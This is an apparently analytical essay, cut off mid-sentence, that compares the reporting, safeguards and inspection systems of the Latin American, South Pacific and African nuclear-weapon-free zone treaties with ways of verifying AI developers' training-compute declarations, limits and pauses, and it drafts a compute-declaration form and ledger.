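# Nuclear-weapon-free zone verification as a model for checking AI training commitments

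## The three treaties and the AI commitments to be checked

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory. Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the first such treaty for a populated region, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in 1967. The South Pacific followed with the Treaty of Rarotonga in 1985, and Africa with the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996. Southeast Asia and Central Asia also have zones. States have little reason to rely on their neighbours' promises unless they can check them, so the treaties of Tlatelolco, Rarotonga and Pelindaba each set up a control system of reports, safeguards, inquiries and inspections to find out whether all parties are complying.

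Promises about the training of powerful AI systems raise a similar problem. A company or government might promise to disclose its largest training projects, keep them below a certain size, or pause them for a while, and its rivals would want evidence. Most published designs for such checks borrow from the worldwide inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They draw much less on the nuclear-weapon-free zones, so a comparison with the zones has to start from the treaty texts and justify each part of the analogy. The comparison seems worth attempting because the zone treaties require checks that nuclear weapons are entirely absent from many states at once, and few of those states have the spy satellites and large intelligence services on which the superpowers relied.

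### What the treaties forbid

The standard definition of a zone comes from the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones* (1975), a resolution that passed by 82 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Arctic Security* reproduces the wording. A group of states must create the zone freely and by treaty, and the General Assembly must recognise it. The treaty must define the total absence of nuclear weapons and how the zone's borders are drawn, and must establish an "international system of verification and control". A region that merely declares itself free of nuclear weapons therefore does not qualify. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also points to Article VII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the global treaty of 1968 under which most states renounce the weapon. Article VII preserves the right of any group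 of states to conclude such regional treaties.

Tlatelolco is older than both texts. Its central ban is in Article 1 of the amended version, *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), from OPANAL, the Mexico City agency that oversees the treaty. The parties promise to use the nuclear material and facilities under their jurisdiction only for peaceful purposes. They also promise to "prohibit and prevent" in their territories the testing, use, manufacture, production or acquisition of nuclear weapons, and their receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any other form of possession. A further paragraph bars them from taking part in, encouraging or authorising the testing, use, manufacture, possession or control of a nuclear weapon, even outside their territories.

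Article 5 of the Tlatelolco Treaty defines a nuclear weapon partly by function, as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. Article 18 lets parties carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons, if they give notice and admit observers. *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that OPANAL's secretariat recommended revising Article 18 in 2010 because such explosions had proved unnecessary for nuclear technology. The two later treaties avoid the problem by banning any "nuclear explosive device", whatever its purpose, including devices in unassembled or partly assembled form. Anyone defining a restricted training run must also choose whether to include purpose in the definition, which would leave inspectors to judge intentions.

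All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean are parties to Tlatelolco, which opened for signature on 14 February 1967. NTI dates its entry into force to 25 April 1969, whereas the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) states that it entered into force for each government individually. The difference arises from Article 29. Entry into force by default required the participation of every state in the region, the outside powers with territories there and all the nuclear powers, but any signatory could waive those conditions for itself. Membership therefore grew one state at a time, and early members were bound by the ban for more than thirty years before Cuba's ratification on 23 October 2002 extended the treaty to the whole region.

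Article 3 of the Treaty of Rarotonga (Centre for International Law, *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty*, 1985) bars each party from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing or controlling a nuclear explosive device anywhere inside or outside the zone. A party also may not seek help in getting one or help another state get one. Under Article 5, each party must prevent the stationing of such devices in its territory, including their storage, deployment and transport on land or inland waters. But each party may admit foreign ships and aircraft to its ports and airfields, so the treaty deliberately leaves open the possibility that visiting craft will bring nuclear weapons into the zone. Article 6 requires parties to prevent nuclear tests in their territory and not to assist or encourage tests by any state.

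South Pacific states signed the Treaty of Rarotonga on 6 August 1985, and it took effect on 11 December 1986 with the eighth ratification, according to NTI. The United Nations' *Treaty of Rarotonga* lists 13 parties: Australia, New Zealand and eleven Pacific island states. That figure is safer than the 14 members given in *Treaty of Rarotonga* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which doesn't name them. The fourteenth may be the Marshall Islands, which signed on 3 March 2025, but PINA, the Pacific's regional news association, described its ratification as still to come.

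Pelindaba has the broadest prohibitions. Article 3 of the Centre for International Law's *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996) forbids research on nuclear explosive devices as well as their development, manufacture, stockpiling, acquisition, possession and control, and it forbids giving or receiving help with any of these. Article 4 prohibits stationing but, like Rarotonga, lets each party decide whether to admit visiting ships and aircraft. Article 5 forbids parties to test devices or assist tests anywhere, and requires them to prohibit tests in their territory. The research ban is probably the hardest of these to check, because safeguards are meant to detect missing nuclear material, and a physicist's calculations about bomb design need not involve any.

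According to NTI's *Pelindaba Treaty*, 47 of Africa's then 53 states signed the treaty in Cairo on 11 April 1996 (the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* gives 12 April as the date it opened for signature). The treaty needed 28 ratifications to enter into force, and Burundi provided the 28th on 15 July 2009, more than thirteen years later. The treaty now has 43 parties. Ten more states, including Egypt, have signed but not ratified it, and South Sudan has not signed.

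### How the control systems compare

All three control systems rest on IAEA safeguards, the agency's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material to check that none goes to weapons. Each treaty adds a regional body. Tlatelolco created OPANAL, which has a General Conference of all parties, a five-member Council and a Secretary General. Pelindaba created the twelve-member African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE). Rarotonga has only a Consultative Committee, a meeting of all parties called by the treaty's director when needed. The details below come from OPANAL's text of Tlatelolco and the Centre for International Law's copies of the two later treaties.

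| | Tlatelolco | Rarotonga | Pelindaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Twice a year: no prohibited activity | When a significant event occurs | Yearly, and after significant events |
| IAEA safeguards | Agreement covering the party's nuclear activities | NPT-type agreement on all peaceful nuclear material | NPT-type agreement on all nuclear material |
| Requests for explanation | Secretary General asks, with Council's approval | Complaining state asks, then Consultative Committee | Complaining state asks (30 days), then AFCONE (45 days) |
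| Inspections | IAEA, which the Council may ask to act | Three inspectors whom the Consultative Committee appoints | IAEA at AFCONE's request; AFCONE may add its own system |

The last row covers special inspections, which are made outside the routine in response to a particular doubt or complaint. Rarotonga is the only one of the three treaties that itself provides for a regional team to carry them out, but its regional body, the Consultative Committee, is the least permanent. The committee held its fourth meeting on 9 June 2026, in the treaty's fortieth year in force, according to PINA's *Pacific reaffirms Nuclear-Free stance as Rarotonga Treaty marks 40 Years* (2026).

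The division of labour makes sense for nuclear material, since a regional agency would gain little by duplicating the IAEA's laboratories and inspectors. The zone treaties therefore contain few measurement techniques of their own. They mostly add rules about who must report to whom, who may demand an explanation, and what happens if the explanation is unconvincing. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA with a working method for accounting for chips and computations, so a zone treaty copied for AI would lack the measurements that these procedures depend on.

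Tlatelolco's Article 12 requires the control system to verify that peaceful facilities are not used to make or test weapons. The system must also verify that nobody carries out prohibited activities in a party's territory with materials or weapons from abroad. Accounting for a state's own declared uranium would not reveal a finished bomb that arrived by ship. Rarotonga's safeguards are meant to verify that no material has gone to explosive devices. Pelindaba's Annex II adds "or for purposes unknown", so a party that cannot say where its material went has a problem even if nobody suspects a bomb.

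### Training runs, chips and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a program feeds it data, measures the error in its output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. A training run is the computation that produces a new model in this way or trains an existing one further.

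The work consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that performs vast numbers of them in parallel. The best-known example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Newer chips are several times faster, but analysts still often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. For a large run, a developer links thousands of chips in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. The computation a group of chips is carrying out at a given time is called its workload.

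The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The compute of a training run, meaning the total work that goes into it, follows from four quantities:

compute = number of chips × maximum speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the computation achieves. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

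That number has legal significance. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its provider. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, uses 10^26, which would take the same ten thousand chips more than nine months. A threshold resembles the Rarotonga definition of a nuclear device in that the developer's intentions are irrelevant to it. A general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is over the European line whether its developer hopes to sell it to schools or to banks. (Lawmakers chose compute because it is easier to count than danger, and the fit between the two is loose.)

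Companies own most AI chips, and governments and universities hold far fewer. The largest holders are American cloud and internet firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the cloud providers among them rent much of their capacity to other businesses. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore train a model on chips owned by a second company in a building owned by a third, and the three may be in different countries.

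### Three kinds of commitment

A developer, or the state where it works, could make several different promises about training, and they call for different evidence.

The mildest commitment is to declare a run. The developer or its government files a compute declaration, which lists the chips the developer holds, its past and planned training runs, and the compute they use. The developer remains free to train whatever it likes. A false statement or an omission breaks the commitment, so a checker has to establish both correctness (what the declaration contains is true) and completeness (it contains everything it should). For example, an accurate declaration of one data centre is incomplete if it omits a second.

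A promise to stay below a limit is harder to check because the checker needs a reasonably exact total. It also requires a rule about what counts as one training run. Without one, a developer could easily get around the limit by training a model in stages, spreading the work over several sites, or adding to an older model. The zone treaties offer little direct precedent because they allow their parties no nuclear weapons at all. The closest is Tlatelolco's Article 18, which requires a party to state in advance the expected force of a peaceful nuclear explosion but sets no maximum.

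Or the developer could agree to a pause, for example by starting no training run above 10^26 FLOP for six months. This looks most like a zone, since the checker has to confirm that something is not happening anywhere. But unlike the zone treaties, a pause has an end date, so if a doubt takes months to resolve, the pause may end first. Pelindaba allows an accused state up to 75 days in all for explanations before AFCONE asks for an inspection, which would use up about two fifths of a six-month pause. Such a delay is perhaps workable in nuclear diplomacy, but it is less clear that it would be in an AI agreement.

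In practice the three commitments overlap. A limit or a pause is very difficult to check without some declaration of where the chips are and what they have been used for, so I would treat the declaration as the basis for the stricter commitments.

### Where the comparison comes under strain

Two features of AI make it doubtful that a control system for nuclear material would work unchanged. One is that the same chips can do permitted or restricted work, depending on the software. Nuclear technology has a similar problem, because uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the zone treaties exist partly for this reason. But turning reactor fuel into bomb material means enriching uranium further or separating plutonium from spent fuel, which takes specialised plants and time, and usually leaves physical traces. A data centre operator only has to load a different program. Chips used to answer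 customers' questions in the morning can be training a new model by the evening, and a visitor would see no difference in the machines. A checker who counts chips can learn how much training an operator could do, but not whether the operator did it.

The other difficulty is that treaties bind states, while firms hold most of the chips. A treaty can still reach firms through their governments. Tlatelolco obliges its parties to prevent the forbidden acts in their territories, whoever commits them, and Rarotonga's safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activities within a party's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Private reactor operators are therefore covered through the governments that license them and answer for them abroad. An AI treaty could work the same way, but governments would need to know what their companies compute, and most countries don't require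 a licence to train a model. A firm can also make a commitment with no government behind it, and the zone treaties' complaints procedures would not work for such a commitment because they are directed at states.

The starting points also differ. Tlatelolco's preamble describes the signatories' territories as "wholly free from nuclear weapons", and the same was true of the states in the other two zones except South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Article 6 of Pelindaba provides for such a past by requiring each party to declare any capability to make nuclear explosive devices, destroy any devices it has made, destroy or convert the factories, and let the IAEA and AFCONE verify the process.

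Leading AI developers are typically in South Africa's position, since they already have the chips, engineers, code and finished models from very large training runs. Most of the commitments under discussion would let them keep all of this and restrict only what they train next. A warhead found in Fiji would be a breach, but ten thousand chips and a large finished model in a data centre may be exactly what the developer declared.

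## Regular reports and advance notice

Reports, such as compute declarations, are the least intrusive part of a control system because nobody has to enter a building or measure anything. All three zone treaties require reports, but on different occasions.

### Three reporting duties

Under Article 14 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, each party sends OPANAL and the IAEA a statement every six months that no prohibited activity has occurred in its territory. It must also send OPANAL a copy of any report it makes to the IAEA that bears on the treaty. The statement contains no data. In November 2018, OPANAL's General Conference adopted a voluntary one-page form for it, which OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reproduces in full. On the form, the government "certifies and declares" that nothing prohibited took place between two dates, and an official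 adds a name, position, signature and stamp.

Pelindaba requires more substantive reports. According to the Centre for International Law's text, Article 13 requires each party to report annually to AFCONE on its nuclear activities and other treaty matters, in a format AFCONE designs, and to report any significant event promptly. Annex II requires the annual report to include the overall conclusions of the IAEA's latest report on its inspections in that country. AFCONE should therefore receive the conclusions of inspectors who have been inside the facilities as well as the government's own account.

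Article 9 of the Treaty of Rarotonga requires each party to report "as soon as possible any significant event within its jurisdiction" that affects the treaty's implementation, but it sets no schedule for regular reports. The treaty's director circulates each report to all the other parties. The Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty does not define "significant event", so a party that broke the treaty would itself have to judge whether the breach was significant enough to report.

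Reporting by event spares small states a lot of empty paperwork, and most of Rarotonga's parties are islands with no nuclear facilities. But it makes a state's silence ambiguous. Tlatelolco also has a duty of the Rarotonga type, in Article 24, which requires parties to notify OPANAL of any international agreement they conclude on the treaty's subject. OPANAL's *Memorandum of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists the latest notice from each state. Haiti's dates from 1973, and Costa Rica and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have never filed one. The list doesn't show whether these states had no agreements to notify or overlooked the duty. When a statement is due every half-year, anyone can see that a state has failed to report as soon as the deadline passes.

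### What an unchecked statement achieves

A government secretly building a bomb would presumably still sign the OPANAL form. Article 14 provides no check on the statements, and the safeguards and inspections that might expose a lie are separate procedures. This raises the question of what the form is for.

Each report makes a named official responsible for vouching for a particular six months, and a careful official will consult other people before signing. OPANAL attributes late reports to bureaucracy, because nuclear regulators and the ministries of energy and foreign affairs all help prepare them. The delays are a nuisance for OPANAL, but the involvement of so many agencies also suggests that having to report leads governments to check their own compliance.

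The other effect comes later, if evidence of a breach turns up. Without a statement, the accused state can argue that it read the treaty differently or had been about to report the matter. With one, the accuser has to show only that the activity took place during the period that the statement covers, and the statement is then false. (The official can still plead ignorance, so proof of a false statement is not always proof of a lie.)

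This second effect could be stronger for companies than for states, because courts can punish the people who sign. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A similar rule for compute would be easier to enforce, because it is usually simpler to prove that a run took place than that a risk assessment was misleading.

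A signed statement makes the consequences of being caught worse, but it does not deter a developer who is confident that no outsider will ever learn what its chips did. Other parts of the control system have to make discovery possible.

Tlatelolco's half-yearly statement covers only the party's own territory, although Article 1 also bars parties from taking part in nuclear weapons work elsewhere. A state that helped with a bomb programme abroad could therefore sign the statement truthfully. The same gap would be serious for AI, since a developer can rent chips in another country and run them from its own offices. A better statement would cover the developer, its affiliates and its contractors, wherever the chips are.

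### How well states report

OPANAL's memorandum lists the date of each state's latest half-yearly statement as of 4 February 2020. If all 33 parties had kept to the schedule, every statement would have been from about the previous seven months, but only 16 were. Another three were from earlier in 2019, and the other 14 were from before 2019. Five states had sent nothing for more than five years, and Barbados's latest statement was from December 1984.

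The record is better for the countries whose reports matter most. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the only countries in the region with nuclear power stations, had all filed since July 2019. Argentina and Brazil have help from ABACC, their joint inspectorate for nuclear material. Brazil told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that ABACC's twice-yearly declarations to OPANAL serve as compliance statements for both countries. Most of the long gaps belong to small states with little to report, such as the Bahamas and Guyana. These gaps are probably due to neglect, but OPANAL can't tell from a missing report whether a state neglected to file it or withheld it.

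More recently, OPANAL has written that more states are using the 2018 form and that compliance has improved as a result. It gives no figures and still counts the half-yearly reports among its main challenges.

Pelindaba's record is weaker. In April 2019, almost ten years after the treaty entered into force, Stott's *The African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE)*, an overview for the London research group VERTIC, found that 12 of the 41 parties had submitted annual reports and 17 had named a national contact point. The difference from Latin America may be partly because a report on a country's nuclear activities takes more work than a signature, and partly because AFCONE was a much younger body than OPANAL.

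AI developers would probably do better than this. Only a few dozen companies can afford very large training runs, most of them employ compliance staff, and governments can fine them under national law for failing to file. Still, the zone treaties' experience suggests keeping the form short and publishing a list of who has filed. OPANAL publishes such a list even though its treaty bars it from disclosing a report's contents without the party's consent.

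### Notice of a peaceful nuclear explosion

A half-yearly report covers past activity, and a training run can finish before the next report is due. For example, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Anyone who wants to watch a run or object to it therefore needs advance notice.

The nearest precedent in the zone treaties is Tlatelolco's Article 18. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and the article kept that option open for Latin America. A party planning such an explosion must tell OPANAL and the IAEA the date "as far in advance as the circumstances require". It must also describe the device and its source, the place and purpose of the explosion, its expected force, the likely fallout, measures to protect people and wildlife, and arrangements for observers.

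OPANAL's Secretary General and technical staff chosen by OPANAL's Council and the IAEA may observe all the preparations and the explosion. They have unrestricted access to the area around the site so they can check whether the device and procedures match what the party announced. The article requires notice and access but does not give either agency a veto.

No party has ever used the procedure for peaceful nuclear explosions in Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco. No state in Latin America or the Caribbean has carried out a nuclear explosion of any kind, and by February 2020, according to OPANAL, 31 of the 33 had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans peaceful explosions along with weapon tests. The treaties of Rarotonga and Pelindaba, which ban peaceful devices too, have no equivalent article. Article 18 therefore shows what governments were once willing to put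 in a treaty, but not whether the procedure would work.

The design still fits large training runs fairly well. It covers a lawful act that is physically close to a forbidden one, and it requires the party to commit beforehand to a number that observers can check. If every run above 10^26 FLOP requires prior notice, an inspector who finds an unannounced run of that size has found a breach, whatever the model was for.

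The analogy has limits. A nuclear explosion happens in a moment at one place, and seismographs in other countries can record it. A training run may last for months, can move between data centres, and produces no comparable signal. Training plans are also likely to change. Developers stop disappointing runs and extend runs that go well, so a model planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could pass 10^26 even if nobody intended that at the start.

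It would help to require notice at half of whatever threshold matters, so that a run that grows past the threshold has already been reported. Developers could also have to amend their notice whenever the expected total changes by more than, say, a fifth. The rule also needs to specify the lead time in days. "As far in advance as the circumstances require" might be adequate for a canal project, but a 29-day training run would be about half finished if notice arrived two weeks after it started.

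### What AI developers already have to report

European law comes closest to Article 18. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. The legislators reasoned that developers allocate computing capacity in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The notice must include information showing that the threshold has been met. Providers must also keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, including the FLOP used, the training time and the number of parameters.

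The EU AI Act's threshold covers the total computation used to train a model, including the first large run (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. Training in stages therefore does not keep a model under the threshold. However, the Act applies to models that providers place on the European market. A developer that trains a model in Texas and keeps it for its own staff may not have to notify the European Commission.

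The American laws are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers of any size that train covered models must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

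New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws, and its independent audits begin in 2028.

The incident reports resemble Rarotonga's duty and share its weakness: a year without reports may mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. California's quarterly summaries somewhat resemble Pelindaba's annual reports. But none of these laws appears to require an equivalent of Tlatelolco's half-yearly statement, in which a developer would declare that it had made no large runs other than those it had listed. California does not require developers to give the state a FLOP figure, and the state may first learn of a run when the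 finished model comes out. The laws mainly address safety practices and incidents, so this gap is hardly a failure, but a government that wanted to check a limit or a pause could not rely on the reports it now receives.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

A compute declaration needs a figure that somebody else can reproduce. For language models the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

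A token is a short piece of text, typically a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used the estimate, which has become standard. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backwards through the model to determine how to adjust the parameters. This adds another 4 FLOP, about twice as much work, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results.

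The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

The estimate works well for this kind of model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate uses the 37 billion figure and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25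 FLOP, well above it. If a form asked only for "parameters", a developer could easily report the wrong number.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem, because a count based on the tokens in the original training data would miss the compute used to generate attempts. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating an attempt, before any parameters are adjusted, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that step alone would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about four fifths of the European threshold. The omission matters more than it used to because developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning since 2024.

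The formula also misses compute that went into a different model. In distillation, a smaller model learns from text that a larger one generates. The smaller model's training run may be modest, even though much of its ability comes from the larger model's training. A rule could count the compute used to generate the text, as the European one does, but regulators would also have to decide whether to count any of the larger model's training. Failed and experimental runs raise a similar question. A developer might make fifty small runs to find the right settings for a big one, and the formula counts only the big one.

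The formula also has smaller errors. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes noticeable with very long documents. Developers also often save memory by having the chips calculate intermediate results twice, which can raise the operations performed from 6 to about 8 per parameter and token. A meter on the chips would then read a third higher than the formula, even though the developer had declared everything correctly. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% for its own threshold, a margin that seems about right for this method.

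### The fields of a compute declaration

No zone treaty or AI law contains a complete form for declaring training compute. One can put together a plausible draft from the treaties' reporting duties and the gaps in the formula:

| Field | What the developer states | Closest treaty precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Name and position of a responsible officer; dates covered | OPANAL's half-yearly form |
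| Chips | Type, number, location and owner, including rented chips | Pelindaba's annual report on nuclear activities |
| Planned runs | Start date, sites, purpose and expected FLOP | Tlatelolco, Article 18 |
| Completed runs | Parameters used per token, tokens, chip-hours, total FLOP and method of estimate | None |
| Other compute | Attempts written in reinforcement learning, artificial data, experiments | None |
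| Ancestry | Earlier models that the run extends or learns from, with their compute | Source of the device, in Article 18 |
| Outside findings | Conclusions of the latest independent audit or inspection | Pelindaba, Annex II |
| Changes | Prompt notice if a run outgrows its plan or moves | Pelindaba, Article 13; Rarotonga, Article 9 |
| Completeness | No other run above the reporting threshold, anywhere, by the company, its affiliates or contractors | Tlatelolco, Article 14, without the limit to one territory |

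The fields would not all need the same timetable. Chip inventories change slowly enough to be reported every six months, planned runs need notice before they start, and the completeness statement should come at fixed intervals so that a missing one is easy to notice. The form includes chip-hours so that a checker can estimate total compute from the hardware and compare it with the estimate from parameters and tokens.

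These reports would contain far more than OPANAL's one-page report, which a fair number of states have failed to send. The burden on developers would probably still be tolerable, because they already track most of these quantities to manage their costs. Secrecy is the harder problem, because planned runs and model designs are commercially valuable, and a developer may resist giving them to a government, especially a foreign one.

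If negotiators had to shorten the form, they should keep the signature, the list of large runs and the completeness statement. The FLOP figures will always be estimates, so a developer caught with a wrong one can blame the method. The developer would find it much harder to explain why a run was missing from a list it had certified as complete.

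## Accounting for nuclear material and for compute

A declaration of training runs is most useful if somebody can compare it with what the chips did. For nuclear material, all three zone treaties leave the equivalent check to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the amount recorded in the books with the amount they count, much as auditors do in a warehouse. This method transfers easily to AI chips but less well to the computing they do, because computing leaves no stock behind to count.

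### The safeguards clauses

Article 13 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in OPANAL's text, requires each party to negotiate an agreement that applies IAEA safeguards to its nuclear activities. Talks must start within 180 days of ratification, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks, barring unforeseen circumstances or force majeure. A party therefore has about two years from ratification to bring its agreement into force.

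The two later treaties, Rarotonga and Pelindaba, count the 18 months from the day the treaty takes effect for the party, which must "take all appropriate steps" to meet the deadline (Rarotonga, Annex 2, in the Centre for International Law's copy; Pelindaba, Article 9 and Annex II). Both annexes require an agreement equivalent to INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for states in the NPT, titled *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

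Under both annexes, the purpose of safeguards is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to explosive devices. Tlatelolco's article on the control system has much the same aim, though it does not use the word "diversion". Pelindaba's extra phrase about "purposes unknown" makes less difference than it seems to, because the IAEA's model agreement contains the same words and Rarotonga's parties accept that standard when they sign their safeguards agreements.

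Accounting under an AI treaty could not start this slowly. In 18 months, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete almost nineteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so accounting would have to start on the day the commitment began.

### How the IAEA balances the books

Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state keeps the accounts and the agency checks them with its own measurements. Each site is first divided into "material balance areas", and the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves each one. The state then reports its opening stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.

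From then on the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state passes each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. These records give the book inventory, which is the amount that ought to be present. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring what is really there. Subtracting one from the other closes the account:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

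Receipts here include any plutonium the area produces, and shipments include waste and known losses. Suppose an area starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. The recorded balance is 220 kg. If the operator finds 218.5 kg, the unexplained difference is 1.5 kg, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for".

Whether a 1.5 kg difference is alarming depends on the kind of material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes separate items, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders and solutions. Inspectors can count items, so the difference should be zero and any other result needs an explanation. Some difference is normal for bulk material, because measurements are never exact and the amounts are hard to determine during processing. The IAEA's formal conclusion for each area is therefore the unexplained amount and its limits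 of accuracy.

On routine inspections, IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, take their own measurements and check the calibration of the operator's instruments. They may visit only agreed points in the plant, and the model agreement limits their time there. The limit averages 50 inspector-days a year per reactor and is at least 450 for a large plutonium plant. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice at such a plant and a week's notice at most other sites, but it may make some routine inspections without warning.

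Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so, and electronic seals log every opening and closing. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, IAEA inspectors return to measure the material again rather than conclude that it is missing.

### Significant quantities and the large-plant problem

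The IAEA needs to know how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how quickly it must find one. It judges size by the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

How quickly inspectors need to detect diverted material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium, with 1–3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA text saying that detection times should roughly match these conversion times. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already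 built its secret workshops and tested the rest of the bomb.

Accounting is weakest at very large plants. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it with an error of 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Analysts usually set the alarm at two or three standard deviations to avoid accusing honest operators. If the 1% is one standard deviation, the plant could lose 160 kg before the difference reached even the lower threshold.

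Balancing the accounts more often helps, but only up to a point. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months and leave a total error of about 23 kg. But if a scale always reads 1% low, the monthly errors add up to the full 80 kg over the year. Someone who knew about the scale could remove 5 kg a month, always within the monthly error, and have 60 kg by the end of the year.

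This is why the IAEA adds seals, cameras and flow measurements to the accounts at such plants. The three zones offer little experience with the problem, since none of their members runs a commercial plant that separates plutonium on this scale. Their safeguards mostly cover reactors, research sites and a few enrichment plants.

### A balance sheet for compute

An AI developer would need two ledgers. The one for chips would look like a reactor's accounts, because chips are items with serial numbers. The number of chips at the start of the period, plus deliveries and minus chips sold or scrapped, should exactly equal the number at the end.

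Inspectors would not have to find every chip. The IAEA calculates the size of its samples with a formula that would suit a data centre just as well:

sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of failing to detect a fraud, and D is the number of missing or fake items the inspector wants to catch. If 1,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of 100,000, an inspector who accepts a 10% chance of failing to detect this needs to check only 230 chips chosen at random. The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a missing or fake chip on sight. A thousand missing chips are worth looking for because 1,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold.

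The ledger for compute looks more like the accounts of the plutonium plant. It starts from the formula for the compute of a training run, applied to everything the chips did in the period:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, 10^26 FLOP take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a full year of running gives 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer then subtracts the compute used for all its declared work, including answering customers, and the remainder is the unexplained compute.

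The number of chips and the time are easy to establish, but utilisation is not. An error of five percentage points over a year gives:

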